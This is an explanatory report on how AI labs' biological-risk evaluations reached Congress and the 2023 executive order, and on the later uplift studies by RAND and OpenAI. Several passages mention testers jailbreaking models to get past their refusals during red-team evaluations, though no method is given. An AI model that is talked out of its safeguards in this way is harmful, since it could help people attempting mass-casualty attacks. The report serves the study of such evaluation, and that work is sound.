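# Lab evaluation evidence in congressional testimony on AI biological risk

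## The July 2023 Senate testimony and the evidence behind it

Companies that build large language models (AI systems trained on text, such as Claude or GPT-4) test them for whether they could help someone cause harm with biology. The companies publish little of the detail because a full account of a dangerous answer would itself be dangerous, so lawmakers usually receive the findings as a summary. An early example came on July 25, 2023, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, testified before the US Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. He said unpublished company tests pointed to a substantial risk that, within two to three years, AI systems would enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks.

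Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, testified alongside Amodei. Four days earlier, seven AI companies, including Anthropic, had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, which Blumenthal thought were too weak. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he wanted to use the hearing "to write real laws, enforceable laws."

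### Red teaming, uplift and the signs of a response

Anthropic's study was an exercise in red teaming, in which people play the part of an adversary to find out what harm a system could help with. A red team can establish that a model gives dangerous answers. Whether those answers make anyone more dangerous is a separate matter, and it turns on uplift: the improvement in a person's performance on a task that comes from having an AI model, compared with having only other resources. The obvious other resource is the internet. To measure uplift, a researcher therefore needs an internet-only baseline, which is the performance of a comparison group that may use the internet but no AI model. In the simplest case:

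uplift = (average score with the model and the internet) − (average score with the internet alone)

A red team that only questions the model can learn about the first term but not the second. Anthropic later adopted this standard. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that researchers should measure a model's usefulness against "the most easily accessible alternative," which it takes to be the internet.

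Both sides in the dispute over Amodei's testimony appeal to tacit knowledge, for opposite purposes. Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that is seldom written down and is usually learned by doing. If laboratory work depends heavily on it, a novice with an excellent chatbot may still fail in the lab. But if a model can supply some of it, for instance by working out why a procedure went wrong, the model offers something that a search engine mostly does not.

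It is also hard to measure whether evidence of this kind influences a legislature, but four signs can be observed. The weakest is attention, when members cite the evidence or ask about it. The second is a bill in which members address the concern. The third is action on the concern by the president or a federal agency, though this is ambiguous because officials can hear the same evidence from the same companies without Congress. The strongest is enacted law. Attention can be seen at the hearing itself, and any other signs come later.

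### The argument, step by step

As Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, set it out, the argument has four steps:

1. Some steps toward causing biological harm require specialized expertise and knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in textbooks.
2. Current AI systems can fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably."
3. A "straightforward extrapolation" indicates what the systems of two to three years later will be able to do.
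4. There is therefore a substantial risk that those systems will fill in all the missing pieces, if nobody puts appropriate guardrails in place.

The six-month study, which Anthropic conducted with biosecurity experts, directly supports the second step. The first rests on the experts' judgment. The argument depends most on the third, which the written testimony supported with a general account of AI progress. Amodei estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that algorithmic efficiency was doubling roughly every year. Amodei wrote that a system's power is roughly the product of the three. Multiplying these rates gives growth of about six- to twentyfold a year, or about thirtyfold to eight-thousandfold over two to three years. These figures describe the inputs to a model, and the testimony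 contained no curve relating them to competence in biology.

Anthropic had some evidence on that point. A week after the hearing, Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the company had compared its newest models with earlier ones and had seen a trend on the difficult steps. The fullest public description came in December 2023 from Rocco Casagrande of Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm that had tested models for Anthropic. *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023), prepared for Senator Chuck Schumer's forum on AI risk, describes a test that simulated models from several months or a year before the study. More than a dozen questions were asked 10,000 times, and the earlier versions did significantly worse. Casagrande thought that a study one year earlier would probably have found the risk to be low. This gives the extrapolation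 empirical support that it lacked in July, but the support is limited because a projection of two to three years rested on about one year of measured improvement.

"Incompletely and unreliably" might also not stay reassuring for long because causing harm generally takes many correct pieces of information in combination, so a modest gain in reliability can produce a large gain over a whole sequence. As an illustration, suppose that a plan needs ten correct answers and that a model's errors are independent. A model that answers each question correctly 80 percent of the time will get all ten right about 11 percent of the time; at 95 percent accuracy, the figure is about 60 percent. In the podcast interview, Amodei treated hallucination, the tendency of models to make up false answers, as what was "keeping us safe" for the time being. The need for every answer to be correct also exposes a weakness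 in the evidence, because an expert tester can recognize a wrong answer and ask again, whereas a novice may not know which of the ten was wrong.

Amodei's spoken testimony differed from his written statement in a few places, including one important difference in the forecast. The written statement forecasts the risk "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place." The spoken version drops that condition from the forecast and goes straight on to large-scale attacks and a "grave threat to U.S. national security." Amodei mentioned Anthropic's own mitigations a moment later, so he did not present disaster as unavoidable. But anyone who wrote down only the central sentence would have recorded a stronger claim than the one in the written statement.

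The degree of confidence shifted too. Amodei used the phrase "substantial risk" in both prepared versions. Answering a question from Blumenthal, he described the biological risks as "likely to come in 2 to 3 years." On the podcast a week later, he sounded less certain, saying "I wouldn't say it's 100%. It could be 50-50." These statements are not strictly inconsistent, since a 50-50 chance of mass-casualty terrorism is a substantial risk, but a legislator deciding how urgently to act could reasonably have asked which one to use. Amodei was more definite about timing. Near the end of the hearing, to focus attention on the biological risks, he said "I would really target 2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024."

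Amodei made three policy requests based on this argument. The first was to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment and chips to finished models that thieves might steal from company servers. The second was a testing and auditing regime that would require new models to pass safety tests before release, with priority given to national security risks such as the misuse of biology. Amodei conceded in writing that strict standards might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome." The third was funding for the science of measurement, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement standards, and a proposed National AI Research Resource. None of the requests addressed the biological side of the problem, such as the sale of made-to-order DNA.

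### What Anthropic disclosed

Amodei acknowledged that he was describing the findings "at a very coarse level of detail." Senators received no scores, number of testers or questions, description of the method, or comparison group, and were not told who the outside experts were. Instead, Amodei reported that Anthropic had briefed a number of government officials, "all of whom found the results disquieting." In his written testimony, he offered a more detailed private briefing to any senator who wanted one, and noted that Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had raised similar concerns before the Senate in March.

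The next day, Anthropic filled some of the gaps in a post on its website, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). The company described the six-month study as "more than 150 hours" of work with biosecurity experts, or about four working weeks if those are hours of one person's time. The experts used a special interface to the model without the monitoring and enforcement tools that protected the public version, and they learned to "jailbreak" the model, or get around its trained refusals. They found that it could sometimes produce accurate, detailed knowledge at an expert level, infrequently in most areas and more often in others. Larger models did better. Anthropic had also developed quantitative evaluations but gave no results from them in the post.

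In the post, Anthropic judged that a model without safeguards could speed up a malicious user's work relative to internet access alone, and could enable some tasks the user could not otherwise do, but that both effects were "likely small today, but growing relatively fast." Neither version of the testimony had included that estimate of size. The post also listed measuring the speedup from models compared with, for example, a search engine as "a very important experiment" for future research. Anthropic had therefore reached a view about uplift before doing the experiment that would measure it.

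The post did not name the outside partner. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) identified it in November as Gryphon Scientific, and reported that Anthropic declined to comment further on the findings. Casagrande's statement to Schumer's forum the next month described the evaluation's design. Gryphon wrote several dozen questions about the knowledge gaps an attacker would face, and asked each at least ten times because a language model gives different answers to the same question. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time, and a few critical ones nearly always.

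### The missing baseline

An obvious objection to this evidence is that it doesn't show what the same people could have found without a model. The anonymous technology blogger 1a3orn (2023) made this objection most forcefully in *Propaganda or Science*. The essay traces the citations on biological risk in a policy paper about open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify) from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. One citation led to a newspaper report of Amodei's testimony, and another to Anthropic's post. Within months, policy researchers were citing the summary that Amodei gave the Senate, although the data behind it was still not public.

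1a3orn argued that evidence about a model must meet at least two conditions to count. The "principle of substitution" requires the model to provide information that people cannot easily get elsewhere. The "blocker principle" requires that lack of that information be a significant part of what stops people from making biological weapons. The essay rated Anthropic's statements as the best evidence in the set and "more than zero evidence" of future risk, but found them impossible to assess against either condition. Anthropic had not said whether the experts also spent 150 hours trying to find the same knowledge on the internet, or whether the advantage would survive if the attacker also had textbooks or subscriptions to scientific journals.

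Amodei had a partial answer to the first condition. On the podcast, he dismissed alarming answers that anyone could find with Google and said that the study had concentrated on steps that are "missing," meaning that the knowledge is scattered across many textbooks or exists only as implicit know-how. On this account, the experts' judgment served as the baseline, because they chose questions that they believed a search engine could not answer. That is better than no baseline, but specialists can be wrong in either direction about what other people would fail to find. Casagrande, whose firm did the testing, wrote that the red-team study alone could not determine whether the knowledge was enabling by itself, or whether a model supplied it better than a search engine "or even a library."

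The disagreement over the second condition concerns tacit knowledge. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet biological weapons programs, told Semafor that each stage of such work requires different, highly trained specialists, and that AI cannot replicate the practical wisdom that comes from working in a laboratory. Amodei claimed that models were beginning to supply some of this knowledge. A red team working through a chat window cannot settle the issue, because the exercise does not require anyone to carry out the laboratory work successfully.

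Defenders of the secrecy replied that the details are hazardous. In the discussion beneath the essay, a commenter who had worked at SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, wrote that people in the field often have evidence they consider too dangerous to share, and that critics who ignore this will misread their behavior. The commenter also conceded that someone convinced by a misreading of secret evidence "is still wrong." 1a3orn accepted most of this but argued that an organization seeking laws on the strength of secret information is making an extraordinary claim in a democracy. Such an organization, in 1a3orn's view, should make its visible reasoning easy to check and pay informed critics to test it.

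The hazard argument is a good reason to withhold the questions and answers, but a much weaker one to withhold the number of testers, the scoring method or the absence of a control group, none of which would help an attacker. Casagrande's statement disclosed several such facts less than five months after the hearing. Private briefings are a reasonable way to share the rest, and at least some took place. At the hearing, Blumenthal mentioned an earlier conversation with Amodei about how Anthropic tested its model, and Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) described Casagrande briefing White House officials in person, with a box of test tubes as a prop. But private briefings give the public, and any scientist who might object, no way to know what the officials heard or how well it supported the conclusion.

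### What the senators did with the claim

The transcript gives a different impression of the hearing from press reports, which suggested that the warning dominated the afternoon. The Reuters report *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (Bartz, 2023) presented senators of both parties as focusing on that danger, although the remarks it quoted from Blumenthal and Hawley were about human extinction, writing laws and what is good for the American people. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) also led with weapons.

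Blumenthal, the chairman, had read the written statements and took up the claim in his opening remarks. He said that "a number of you have put the timeline at 2 years" for the most severe biological dangers, and that it might be shorter. The claim had been of a substantial risk in two to three years, but Blumenthal shortened this to two and described the risk as something "we see." In the same speech he listed rules that already had support in the subcommittee, including licensing for high-risk AI development and independent testing and auditing. He was therefore already inclined to grant Amodei's second request, which makes it difficult to credit the biological evidence with the idea.

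None of the questions in the first round was about biology. Blumenthal asked all three witnesses about threats to the 2024 election. Hawley asked Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic and whether Google might build Claude into its search engine. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked about fake political videos, phone scams that imitate a grandchild's voice, and researchers' access to social media data. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, raised privacy and musicians' livelihoods.

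Blumenthal returned to biology in the second round, describing a "superhuman AI" that could "on its own, develop a pandemic virus," and asked whether countermeasures were within human reach. Anthropic had instead studied whether a chatbot could help a person who wanted to do harm. Amodei did not dwell on the difference. He put both dangers on one timeline, with autonomous systems somewhat later, and then said that without a way to measure the risk, any regulation would be "a rubber stamp."

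Hawley's second round of questions covered chips, China, a possible invasion of Taiwan, and the low pay of Kenyan workers who had screened violent material for OpenAI. Of Amodei's three requests, Hawley pursued only supply chain security, mainly by asking about dependence on China. Later he asked each witness what Congress should do right away. In his answer, Amodei named 2025 and 2026 and warned that without restraints by then "we're going to have a really bad time." Hawley then asked whether AI companies should have to pay people for the use of their personal data.

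Blumenthal, the chairman, came closer than any other senator to asking about the evidence itself. Near the end of the hearing, he recalled Amodei telling him that Anthropic used leading biosecurity experts to test its model, while another company gave the same task to graduate students. He asked whether the law should set qualifications for people who test AI models. Amodei was sympathetic and agreed that testers needed a very high level of expertise, but he cared more that the rules could change as testers discovered which of their tests had been misleading. Nobody asked what Anthropic's testers had compared the model with, or how often it had been right.

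The day after the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal's office published an account of it, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders About Principles for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, with sections on election security, rogue AI, national security, incident reporting, open-source models and guardrails. The account does not mention Anthropic's biology study, and it mentions a pandemic virus only under rogue AI, as something a machine might make on its own.

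## How biological risk entered the October 2023 executive order

On October 30, 2023, three months after the hearing, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence. It made biological weapons part of the legal definition of a powerful AI model and assigned several federal agencies work on the danger. Congress did not vote on it, because an executive order directs agencies under powers the president already holds. A later president can also cancel one, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* dates this order's rescission to January 20, 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office.

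### Provisions that rest on testing

The central legal category in the executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is the "dual-use foundation model." Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and works across many contexts. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks are cyberattacks, evading human control and "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

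A model can fall under the order even if its maker has added safeguards. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, explained why in a 2023 CNAS commentary: anyone who can retrain a model can remove its refusals, sometimes for a few hundred dollars.

Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, to make companies report on these models. The Commerce Department had 90 days to impose the requirement. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected finished models against theft, and the results of their red teaming. NIST was to write guidance for the tests, and until it did, companies had to report the results of any red teaming they had done on whether a model lowered the barrier to biological weapons for non-state actors, and on several other hazards.

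The interim rule fell well short of the mandatory pre-release tests that Amodei had requested. Companies had to report the results of any biological tests they ran, but they did not have to run any, and they could release a model even if its results were alarming. The reports went to the government and did not have to be published, so outside scientists were no better able to check the evidence than they had been in July.

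The danger the order defines does not quite match the test it prescribes. Whether a model lowers a barrier depends on how high the barrier was without it, so the definition is about uplift, particularly for non-experts. However, the order defines red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in a system, which needs neither a comparison group nor novices. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, an explainer from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, listed as unanswered the related question of what framework experts would use to judge biological risk with and without AI tools.

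Other provisions would have produced more tests. NIST had 270 days to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, with biosecurity and cybersecurity as the priorities. The Energy Department had the same time to plan tools for checking whether models could produce outputs that amount to biological threats. The tools had to be able to assess "near-term extrapolations of AI systems' capabilities," and Amodei's forecast depended on such an extrapolation. The order partly met his request for measurement work at NIST, but a president cannot appropriate money for it.

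The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, "with a particular focus on biological weapons." It had to consult AI companies and outside model evaluators, then tell the president which types of model might pose a risk and how to regulate their training, release and use. The department needed test results to do this, and the companies held most of them.

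### Provisions that make sense without test results

The order used computing power to determine which models the reporting duty covered, because officials could apply that measure before anyone had tested a model. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations (individual steps of arithmetic). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of organisms, the threshold was 10^23, a thousandth as much.

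Neither number measures what a model can do in biology. The lower one covers models that work directly with biological sequences, which Anthropic's red team had not studied because its testers put questions to a chatbot. The tests of Claude are therefore very unlikely to have persuaded the drafters to treat sequence models more strictly. These models also fit the order's main definition poorly, because it calls for broad training data and theirs is specialized.

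Biden also told the Defense Department to commission a study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government on science. The contract was due within 120 days. The study was to cover how AI could increase biosecurity risks, including through generative models trained on biological data, and how it could reduce them. It was also to consider what might happen if developers trained models on the government's own pathogen data. Biden separately instructed agencies to review their data for anything that could aid weapons development if released. Uncertainty about the risks was reason enough for both measures, and both would still have had a purpose if current chatbots had been found to offer little uplift.

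The most practical biological measure concerned nucleic acid synthesis screening, in which sellers of made-to-order DNA and RNA check what is ordered and who is ordering it. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had 180 days to write a framework encouraging sellers to screen. Within another 180 days, agencies that fund life-science research were to require their grantees to buy only from sellers that followed the framework. NIST would work with the industry on technical specifications, and Homeland Security would design ways to stress-test the screening.

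The executive order justifies screening partly by the possibility that AI will increase the misuse of synthetic DNA. But the case for screening does not depend on AI uplift, because a seller who refuses a dangerous request stops the buyer whether or not the buyer used AI. The weak point is the funding condition, which binds federally funded researchers, who are not the main concern. It protects against other buyers only if sellers respond by screening all their customers.

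### Warnings that reached Washington before the hearing

Concern about AI and biological weapons predated Anthropic's study. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center cites a September 2022 newspaper report in which Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, called AI-powered biological warfare the "biggest issue." On March 8, 2023, Jason Matheny of RAND testified before the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, and Amodei later cited that testimony. Matheny had held several senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). His views could therefore have reached officials without the Senate hearing.

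The clearest known link between company testing and the White House is a briefing by Rocco Casagrande of Gryphon Scientific, the firm that tested Claude for Anthropic. Bloomberg's *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* (2024), a podcast episode that draws on interviews with people who were in the room, places the briefing in the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, beside the West Wing, in April 2023, about three months before Amodei testified. By Casagrande's account, his firm had been working with AI developers since February.

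Casagrande brought a small black box containing a dozen test tubes of synthetic DNA, which he called a stunt. Accounts differ on where the contents came from. Bloomberg describes the box immediately after the Claude tests. In *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, a New York Times article, Dance reports that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, consulted OpenAI's ChatGPT, filled the tubes, and packed them in a box that an unnamed colleague took to a White House meeting. The two accounts are consistent if Casagrande was the colleague. In that case, Anthropic's testing helps explain why he was briefing officials, but the box they remembered came from Esvelt's session with ChatGPT.

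Like the red-team study, the box was weak evidence of uplift because the user was an expert and there was no comparison group. It was better evidence about the DNA trade, since somebody had managed to obtain the contents. Bloomberg's reporter, Riley Griffin, said Casagrande was also worried that chatbots could advise buyers on avoiding sellers' checks. Griffin concluded that these early briefings were "the beginning point of a massive undertaking by government." Griffin had spoken to the officials involved, so that judgment deserves some weight, but they were recalling events from more than a year earlier and would remember a box of test tubes more easily than a memo.

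The companies had other contacts with the White House that spring and summer. On May 4, officials summoned the heads of the large technology firms because they feared that companies were "running blindly" into a technology that could do serious harm, according to AFP's *White House summons tech giants over AI dangers* (2023). Associated Press' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards* (2023) reported that on July 21 the administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) on testing, cybersecurity, insider threats and the labeling of AI-made content. The White House named biosecurity among the risks that the testing should address. The same day, Biden said he intended to take executive action on AI soon, according to The Washington Times (2023).

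The briefings of officials that Amodei mentioned in his testimony must have taken place by July 25. He gave no names or dates, so it is impossible to tell whether any of those officials later worked on the order.

### RAND and the drafting

RAND was more directly involved in drafting the order than any of these visitors. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND staff, including a senior information scientist, had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked particularly on section 4, which contains the biological provisions. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, raised the report in a letter to Matheny dated September 13, 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz wrote that Matheny had openly said, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND was helping with it.

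RAND's spokesperson described a smaller role, saying that it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz regarded this as an attempt to minimize the work. The two descriptions overlap, since a recommendation can take the form of draft text, and they differ mainly over how much RAND provided. Cruz also wrote that the order included all six policy recommendations from Jeff Alstott, a RAND official who testified before a Senate subcommittee on September 19, 2023. The match could mean that RAND supplied the ideas, or that Alstott was publicly backing measures he knew the White House was already considering.

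Cruz was mainly concerned with speech. He described section 4 as a plan to control what Americans could see and share, and called the harms behind it "amorphous." That description fits the biological provisions poorly, because they name the weapons, the kinds of user and the tests. Cruz also argued that the order would protect established AI companies. The reporting duty fell on whoever trained the largest models, which at first meant those same companies, although a large firm can afford compliance more easily than a newcomer.

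His questions about money and overlapping roles are harder to dismiss. Cruz said that RAND received $16 million in 2023 from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, and the foundation's own pages support that total. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation* records a gift of $10.5 million in October 2023, and another of its pages records an earlier gift of $5.5 million, both for Matheny to spend at his discretion. Cruz was wrong to call the foundation the charitable arm of the AI companies, but there was a connection. The Washington Examiner reported that its main funders were the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and that Moskovitz had been a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round. Matheny, who headed an institute that was helping to write rules for Anthropic, was also one of the five original members of the trust that Anthropic set up to help oversee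 the company, which it announced in September 2023.

The Examiner also reported that Matheny, while at the White House, had brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET, which Matheny had founded and Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. Buchanan replied that he had followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff." The newspaper cautioned that donors often choose people who already agree with them, so a grant does not show that the donor dictated anyone's opinions. The October gift can hardly have paid for much of the drafting, since Biden signed the order that month. The ties are still a good reason to ask what RAND wrote, as Cruz did. According to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role*, he also asked about every meeting between RAND and federal employees from June 1 to November 1, 2023.

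### What the dates can settle

Biden announced that he planned to issue an order four days before Amodei testified on July 25, so the testimony did not prompt that decision. It could still have affected the order's contents over the next three months. Testing this would require dated drafts from before and after the testimony, or a drafter's account of what changed and why.

Screening was not among Amodei's requests, and the order refers to existing government guidance on it, so the idea must have come from somewhere else. The biosecurity specialists around RAND and Gryphon are more likely to have advocated it. The interim reporting rule is the best sign in the text that company testing influenced the order, because officials were unlikely to demand the results of red teaming on biological weapons unless they knew that companies were doing it. However, the rule suggests only that the drafters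 knew about the tests, and they could have written it without finding the results convincing.

The routes also overlapped. Casagrande's firm tested models for Anthropic and worked with RAND. Amodei cited Matheny, who became a trustee of Anthropic. An official who heard the same warning from all three men might have taken it for three separate confirmations, though much of it came from one small circle. Buchanan has since said, in remarks reported by AlterNet, that the administration was "very alert" to the biological risk, and pointed to the order's long section on it. He now advises Anthropic, and his statement does not establish which evidence prompted the concern.

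When Biden signed the order, nobody had published a study of biological uplift that compared people using a language model with people using only the internet. Five weeks later, Casagrande told Schumer's forum that nobody had yet done a large enough comparison to establish how much language models could help a malicious actor. By then RAND, with Gryphon's help, had run a small comparison, which it published in January 2024.

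## The RAND and OpenAI studies of 2024 and the trials that followed

RAND published its comparison on January 25, 2024, and OpenAI published a larger one six days later. Both studies had the internet-only baseline that Anthropic's red team lacked. Neither study detected an effect, but a null result does not show that the effect is zero.

### RAND's attack plans

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest organized researchers into teams of three and asked each team to plan a biological attack on paper. They wrote four scenarios that set out an attacker's aims, location and resources, and gave each scenario to three teams. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a chatbot, which RAND identified only as "LLM A" or "LLM B". Assignment was random. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to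 80 hours on the plan.

Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (wholly unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND multiplied each plan's biological and operational scores and took the square root to get a viability score. This method penalizes plans with uneven scores. For example, scores of 4 and 9 give 6, while a simple average would give 6.5.

The internet-only teams averaged 3.52, those with LLM A 3.64 and those with LLM B 2.96. Together, the chatbot teams averaged 0.22 points lower than the internet-only teams. The p-value was 0.64, so a gap at least that large would occur about 64 percent of the time if chatbots made no difference. No plan reached the satisfactory range, which began at 7.

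Twelve teams is a very small sample. Mouton and colleagues wrote that it could have detected a difference of about 1.0 point, and that detecting one of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. The first figure overstates the study's sensitivity, because 1.0 point is roughly the gap at which the result would just have reached significance, and a study misses a true effect of that size about half the time. Researchers usually aim for at least 80 percent statistical power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it is real. Based on the team scores in the report, the true difference would have had to be about 1.4 points for the study to have that much power. The same scores give a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better.

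The makeup of a team mattered more than its access to a chatbot. RAND added three teams to one scenario. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and the third was skilled at jailbreaking. The three teams in that scenario that used LLM B scored 1.25, 3.24 and 5.24. The jailbreakers had the top score, but their chat logs and interviews indicated that it came from reading academic papers and hardly at all from the model. Their score was probably also inflated, because only four experts judged the plan, and they did so without the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

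Safeguards affected the result too. LLM A refused so many detailed questions that most teams using it went back to ordinary internet research. Anthropic's experts had learned to get around such refusals, so the two exercises did not test the same thing.

RAND acknowledged in its report that its results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk," but its publicity was less careful. A newsletter item, RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), said the results suggested that today's models "do not increase the operational risk" of an attack by a nonstate actor. The press release made a similar statement. Matthew Walsh (2024) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the release's statement "may be an overstatement" because RAND had studied only the writing of plans. The small sample is at least as good a reason to object, because a study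 that could easily miss a one-point improvement cannot establish that there was none.

### OpenAI's hundred participants

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. In each group, 25 people were randomly assigned to use GPT-4 and the internet, and 25 to use the internet alone. Everyone completed five written tasks in a supervised session of up to five hours. Gryphon Scientific, which had tested Claude for Anthropic and supplied two of RAND's eight judges, wrote the tasks and the scoring rubrics. The graders did not know who had used the model.

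The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. The students had the standard version, and some spent time trying to get around its refusals, which makes the two groups hard to compare.

Experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher out of 10 on accuracy than experts without it, and students with the model scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. On completeness, the differences were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students, though OpenAI noted that models write at length while people searching the web do not always record everything they find. None of these differences was statistically significant. OpenAI summarized the finding as "at most a mild uplift."

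A worked example gives an idea of how much a trial of this size can miss. With a conventional two-sided test at the 5 percent level, 80 percent power requires a true difference of about:

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 ÷ 25) ≈ 0.8 standard deviations

Here 25 is the number of people in each group, 1.96 is the cutoff for significance and 0.84 is the extra margin needed for 80 percent power. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. Assuming it was 2 points, the true difference had to be about 1.6 points for the trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The trial would have detected a true gain of 0.88 points only about a third of the time, and one of 0.25 points about 7 percent of the time.

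OpenAI's test was probably stricter than this. The company used one-sided tests, which make significance easier to reach, but it also applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 possible comparisons. Correcting for all of them would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.001 and raise the detectable difference in the example to about 2.2 points. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy, without the correction.

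Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, focused on that footnote. The correction is meant to stop researchers from running many tests and reporting the one that succeeds by luck. OpenAI had one obvious question, whether the model made people more accurate, and Marcus argued that a single ordinary test should have been enough to answer it. His argument is persuasive, particularly since OpenAI itself wrote that in a study meant as a warning system, missing a real danger may be far worse than a false alarm.

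Marcus's argument about the high scores was weaker. On each of the five tasks, more experts scored at least 8 out of 10 with the model than without it, and he compared this to flipping five coins and getting five tails, a 1-in-32 chance. But the same 50 experts did every task, so the results are not independent, as coin flips are. He also pointed to one task on which four of 25 experts succeeded with the model and one of 25 without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favor about one time in six, and the correction guards against singling out one task after seeing the scores.

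OpenAI also listed several limits of its study. GPT-4 had no browsing or data analysis tools in the trial, so the results may understate what it could do with them. The tasks measured access to information and involved no laboratory work. Nobody knew how large an improvement would have to be before it was dangerous. OpenAI also found that detailed instructions were already easy to find online. Since bioterrorism was nonetheless rare, it inferred that laboratory access and expertise were more likely obstacles than information. By 1a3orn's "blocker principle," this inference weakens the 2023 evidence.

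### What the null results meant for the forecast

Amodei had forecast what the models of 2025 and 2026 would do, and both studies tested models from 2023, so neither null result refutes him. Anthropic had judged in July 2023 that the uplift was "likely small today," and small studies usually fail to detect a small effect. RAND added that it had not measured how far existing models fell short of being useful for planning an attack, which left open whether the next generation would close that gap or whether any ever would.

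The studies do not support his extrapolation either. To measure a trend, researchers must give at least two generations of model the same tasks, and neither study compared generations. Comparing RAND's scores with OpenAI's would not show a trend, because the studies used different participants, tasks and scales.

### Knowledge tests, written plans and laboratory work

The later evidence looks very different depending on whether researchers tested a model's knowledge, a person's written plan or a person's hands-on work with biological materials in a wet lab.

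Models did best on tests of knowledge. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems. Troubleshooting is part of the know-how that Amodei had said models were beginning to supply.

A high score can still exaggerate the help a beginner would get. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on one set of biology questions, but 0.81 if only the best of 30 attempts at each question counted. Anthropic relied on the lower figure because someone planning an attack could not tell which answers were correct. Gryphon's 2023 tests, which also used repeated questioning, have the same problem.

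Company trials began to find the uplift in written planning that RAND and OpenAI had not found. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested how much a version without safeguards could help a novice trying to create a biological weapon. According to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, biosecurity experts graded the trials, and Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that performance with the model was "significantly greater" than with Google search or earlier models. The comparison with earlier models is important because the 2023 extrapolation was based on so little data of this kind. In 2026 Anthropic also reported a significant difference among biologists with PhDs in its tests of Claude Mythos Preview. Participants with AI help scored 0.64 out of 1 on written protocols and those with only the internet scored 0.37, though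 even the best plans were not fully viable.

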